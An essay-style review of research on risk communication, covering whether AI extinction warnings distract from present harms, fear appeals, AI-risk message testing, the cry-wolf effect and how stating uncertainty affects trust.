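The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, overstated a different finding. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. This doesn't show that they found immediate harms more alarming, since people can think a flat tyre much more likely than a fatal crash without being more alarmed by it.

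A survey also has room to ask everyone about present harms, which brings the subject to mind even for people who have just read about extinction. A newspaper with limited space may not run the story about biased decisions, and a parliamentary committee may spend its only hearing on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Bryce and colleagues found this kind of crowding out in news coverage during the pandemic, and it can happen without any reader changing their mind.

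The complaint that extinction talk distracts institutions from present harms needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this complaint into steps. If extinction talk is supposed to distract by increasing hype and investment in AI, a critic would have to show that investment rose, that extinction talk caused the rise, and that the money drew attention away from present harms. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have attracted the investment by itself, and the faster development could then have made people worry about extinction.

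Hoes and Gilardi collected some data that would allow a stricter test. Participants in the earlier studies also ranked their concerns and could sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the published paper concentrates on the separate ratings. Ratings can all rise together, whereas a ranking forces people to put one concern below another. The data are public, so other researchers could run this test.

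### Whether fear leads to action

Health campaigners have argued about scare tactics since at least the 1960s. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, but the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they do not work.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest analysis, supports the campaigners who use fear. It pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

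Frightening messages worked better with an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message asks or that doing it will help. Messages without one still did not backfire. Messages also worked better if they stressed both how bad the danger was and that it threatened the reader personally, and if they asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, instead of a lasting habit. The pooled results did not support an older theory that people stop paying attention when a message is too frightening.

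Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Their conclusion concerns average effects, and individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

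There is also less evidence about what people do than about what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, as many people took a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart without frightening content as after seeing one with it.

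Health messages can recommend something that protects the reader soon, which warnings about long-term risks mostly cannot. Someone frightened of tetanus can get a vaccine this week, but a reader frightened by the harvest study can do almost nothing personally about crops in 2060, so an honest efficacy statement would have to be about joining other people to change policy. Readers also may not feel personally at risk from something decades away, even extinction, which threatens everybody.

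*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one of them, participants reported their feelings about climate change before and after reading a bleak, illustrated account of its consequences. The account included a warning that readers who feared melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

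All participants then answered questions about climate change and climate policy, and those who used social media said whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy. At the end, participants could have trees planted by searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

The bleak text raised willingness to share the tip by 12.1% (94% credible interval 9.8% to 14.6%), the largest effect of any intervention on sharing. The largest gains in belief (2.3 points out of 100) and policy support (2.6 points) came from other interventions. But people who read the bleak text planted fewer trees than those who read Dickens. The text also reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

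These results may mean that fear makes people talk and then leaves them too discouraged to work, or that participants ran out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and the tree task always came last. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the bleak text was not one of them. The experiment can't separate discouragement from fatigue, and searching for numbers is an odd proxy for actions such as insulating a house or going to a protest.

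Participants offered to share a practical tip with nothing frightening in it, so the sharing result does not mean that they wanted to spread gloom. The result still matters for interpreting platform data, because a campaign that judged its messages by shares would choose the bleak text and miss its effect on tree planting. Experts might not have warned the campaign about that effect either. In a linked study, academics predicted the interventions' effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict their effects on tree planting.

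### Jobs, children and extinction

For AI, the nearest comparison comes from campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand regulation that would reduce catastrophic risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that the way to do this is to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but their data support a narrower conclusion.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey testing which of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse,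 with existential risk last.

This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The survey also didn't give people the chance to sign anything, and people are not always good at predicting what would persuade them. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. A message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality did this to the mental health theme, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same to that theme. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people do not reject a danger just because it is catastrophic.

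According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the results section, however, it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They concede that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. The first explanation also fits poorly with the research on fear appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, and in 89 of them the messages mentioned death. They tested three predictions about when mentioning death would help or hurt a message's effectiveness, and found support for none of them.

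The rest of the argument is a political strategy that the survey does not test. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could produce laws on safety testing and independent audits, and that those laws would also help against larger dangers. They think environmental policy grew in a similar way, out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. A campaigner could reasonably follow their advice on which message to lead with and still doubt that it will reduce the risk of extinction.

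People who spend an hour on the subject may react differently from people choosing between one-line messages. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and afterwards.

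Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both polls. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but this is mostly a product of the answer options. People chose among seven ranges, and each range was replaced by its midpoint in the analysis, so the median could only move from one midpoint to another. Most people (54 of the 89) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

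| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their opinions most, as one would expect if warnings have more effect when the danger is unfamiliar. The fall among self-described experts came from two people.

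The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and its starting estimates were far higher than those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The Harvard respondents also had to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies, which probably raised their answers. Kestin and Soares had no control group. Polling a second audience before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change when people are asked the same question twice, and how far people try to please the speaker in front of them. The averages include only the 89 people who answered both polls and leave out another 40 who answered only the first. If some of those 40 left because they were unconvinced, the averages overstate how far the whole audience moved. The study also had no later poll and did not measure action,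 so it does not show whether the change lasted or led to anything.

### False alarms and missed dates

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people trust warnings less, or respond to them less, after earlier ones proved false. Asayama and colleagues feared that climate deadlines would cause this effect. Psychologists have studied it mostly with weather forecasts, because forecasters can issue a new forecast soon after a wrong one.

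In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads unsalted brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often a computer advised salting on nights that stayed above freezing. Participants made worse decisions when these false alarms were very common or very rare. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

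Earlier road-salting experiments, which the same two researchers published in 2012, help to explain why the probability was useful. When forecasts became less accurate, people who had received only a predicted temperature grew more reluctant to act on them than people who had also received a probability. A mild morning shows that a forecast of "frost tonight" was wrong, but it is consistent with "a 30% chance of frost."

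Studies outside the laboratory conflict on the effects of false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), they found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Tornado deaths could also vary with housing or the time of day, and the survey relied on people's reports of their own behaviour.

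Warnings of global catastrophe take decades to expire, if they have a date at all, while a tornado warning expires within the hour and people in the path of storms may hear several in a season. In *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts*, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed. About 43% of all the predictions included no mention of uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck argue that failed predictions damage the credibility of climate science. This is plausible, but they counted predictions and did not measure trust, and many people may never have heard of the failed predictions until a critic collected them.

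Their point about uncertainty is more useful, because the same uneventful period can refute one warning and barely weaken another. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely: that the chance of a catastrophe this decade is 10%, and that it is practically zero. If the decade passes safely, which was 90% likely on the first view and practically certain on the second, belief in the first should fall from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. If the first view had been that catastrophe was certain, a safe decade would reduce belief in it to zero.

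Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would therefore lose little credibility if humanity is still here in September 2036. Headlines that turned "could" and "by the end of the decade" into a definite prediction for 2030 would look foolish by 2031, and readers who saw only the headline might blame the researchers. Even a carefully stated warning becomes easier to discredit when someone who passes it on leaves out the probability.

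Careful forecasters can still be judged on their records. If 48 independent warnings each gave a 10% chance, about five should come true, and the probability that none would is 0.9⁴⁸, or roughly 0.6%. A long run of warnings that didn't come true would therefore count against even modest estimates. Climate predictions are not independent, though, since many describe the same future in different words. As Rode pointed out, people can only observe forecasts of human extinction failing, because nobody would be left to record a success, so the record of those forecasts cannot be fair.

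### Whether stating uncertainty weakens a warning

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect that mentioning it will reduce people's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

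In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw the figure with a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. Only the falls caused by the sentence were statistically significant.

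The third experiment used a news story about a fall in unemployment and compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty with a plain figure.

| Wording | Did readers see the figure as more uncertain? | Did trust in the number fall significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | Yes | No |
| "between 17,000 and 215,000" | Yes | Yes |
| "116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | Yes |
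| "an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | Yes |
| "some uncertainty around this figure", with no range | Yes | Yes |
| "a range around this figure", without giving it | Yes | No |
| "an estimated 116,000" | No | No |

None of the wordings significantly reduced trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures. The word "estimated" did no harm to trust, but only because readers took no notice of it. Giving a range beside the central figure worked best, because it made the uncertainty visible and exact without significantly reducing trust. Readers trusted the same range less when it appeared without the central figure.

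A fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union to Britain. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they did not react differently to the uncertainty. The plus-or-minus format did not significantly reduce trust in this experiment, so its poor result in the table may not be general. Combining all four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range beside the figure lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and an explicit verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range, which was not significant, and by 0.21 with the verbal statement.

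The BBC test is the most realistic. On 15 October 2019 the BBC website randomly showed readers one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw a plain 3.9%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. The range was narrow, and readers who answer a survey about statistics may be unusually tolerant of them.

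These were all facts about the present or past. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) covers COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, when the uncertainty was large and people were frightened. In the first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries were told that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Trust fell only slightly when more was added to this figure. On a seven-point scale, adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the people who had produced the figure by 0.12, while the range had no significant effect on that trust.

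In the second study, some of the 2,309 British participants read an estimate of recent daily deaths, and others read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week, sometimes with the range 371 to 1,081. People thought the forecast was less certain than the estimate but trusted it just as much. Adding the range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source, but the vague sentence again reduced trust in the number.

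Kerr and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers that had different results. In one, people trusted scientists less after seeing future COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. In others, uncertainty increased trust in earthquake and climate projections. Kerr and colleagues' own two studies found no increase in trust. Giving a range probably won't reduce trust much, but it can't be relied on to increase it.

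A warning needs to raise concern as well as earn trust, and readers could trust a careful statement completely without feeling any concern. None of these experiments used a warning of catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, where adding uncertainty did not noticeably change how people said they felt, but tigers and unemployment figures probably frightened few of them to begin with.

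The results still give some guidance on wording. The Atlantic current study could have been announced with the estimate "around 2057 (range 2025 to 2095)", which resembles the format that kept readers' trust and makes it harder to mistake 2025 for the forecast. Springer Nature's "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095" resembles the range without a central figure. Saying only that the timing is uncertain would also be accurate, but it is the wording most likely to make people doubt the number, and opponents could quote it. Hedging words such as "could" seem fairly safe. In one study that Kerr and colleagues cite, "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible.

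Concern depends more on what else the message contains. In the fear research, messages worked well when they paired a severe danger with a useful action, and the road-salting studies suggest that stating a probability can help people act and keep their trust when a forecast freeze doesn't happen. A harvest warning based on these findings would give the 10% chance and the years 2040 to 2090, describe what three failed harvests would do to food supplies, name a policy that would lower the odds, and leave out the countdown. A press office could write this in two sentences, but newsrooms dropped most explicit caveats in the press-release trial. In one chain experiment, even giving people the original documents did not clearly undo a slant that earlier speakers had added.

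A caveat such as "in one model" is harder to keep than a numerical range. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number, which a range can express, from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence, which is usually expressed as a list of caveats. Their experiments covered only the first kind. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe involve mostly the second kind, because they rest on researchers' judgement. Writing "10% (range 5% to 20%)" would make that judgement look like a measurement, and readers might trust it more than they should.
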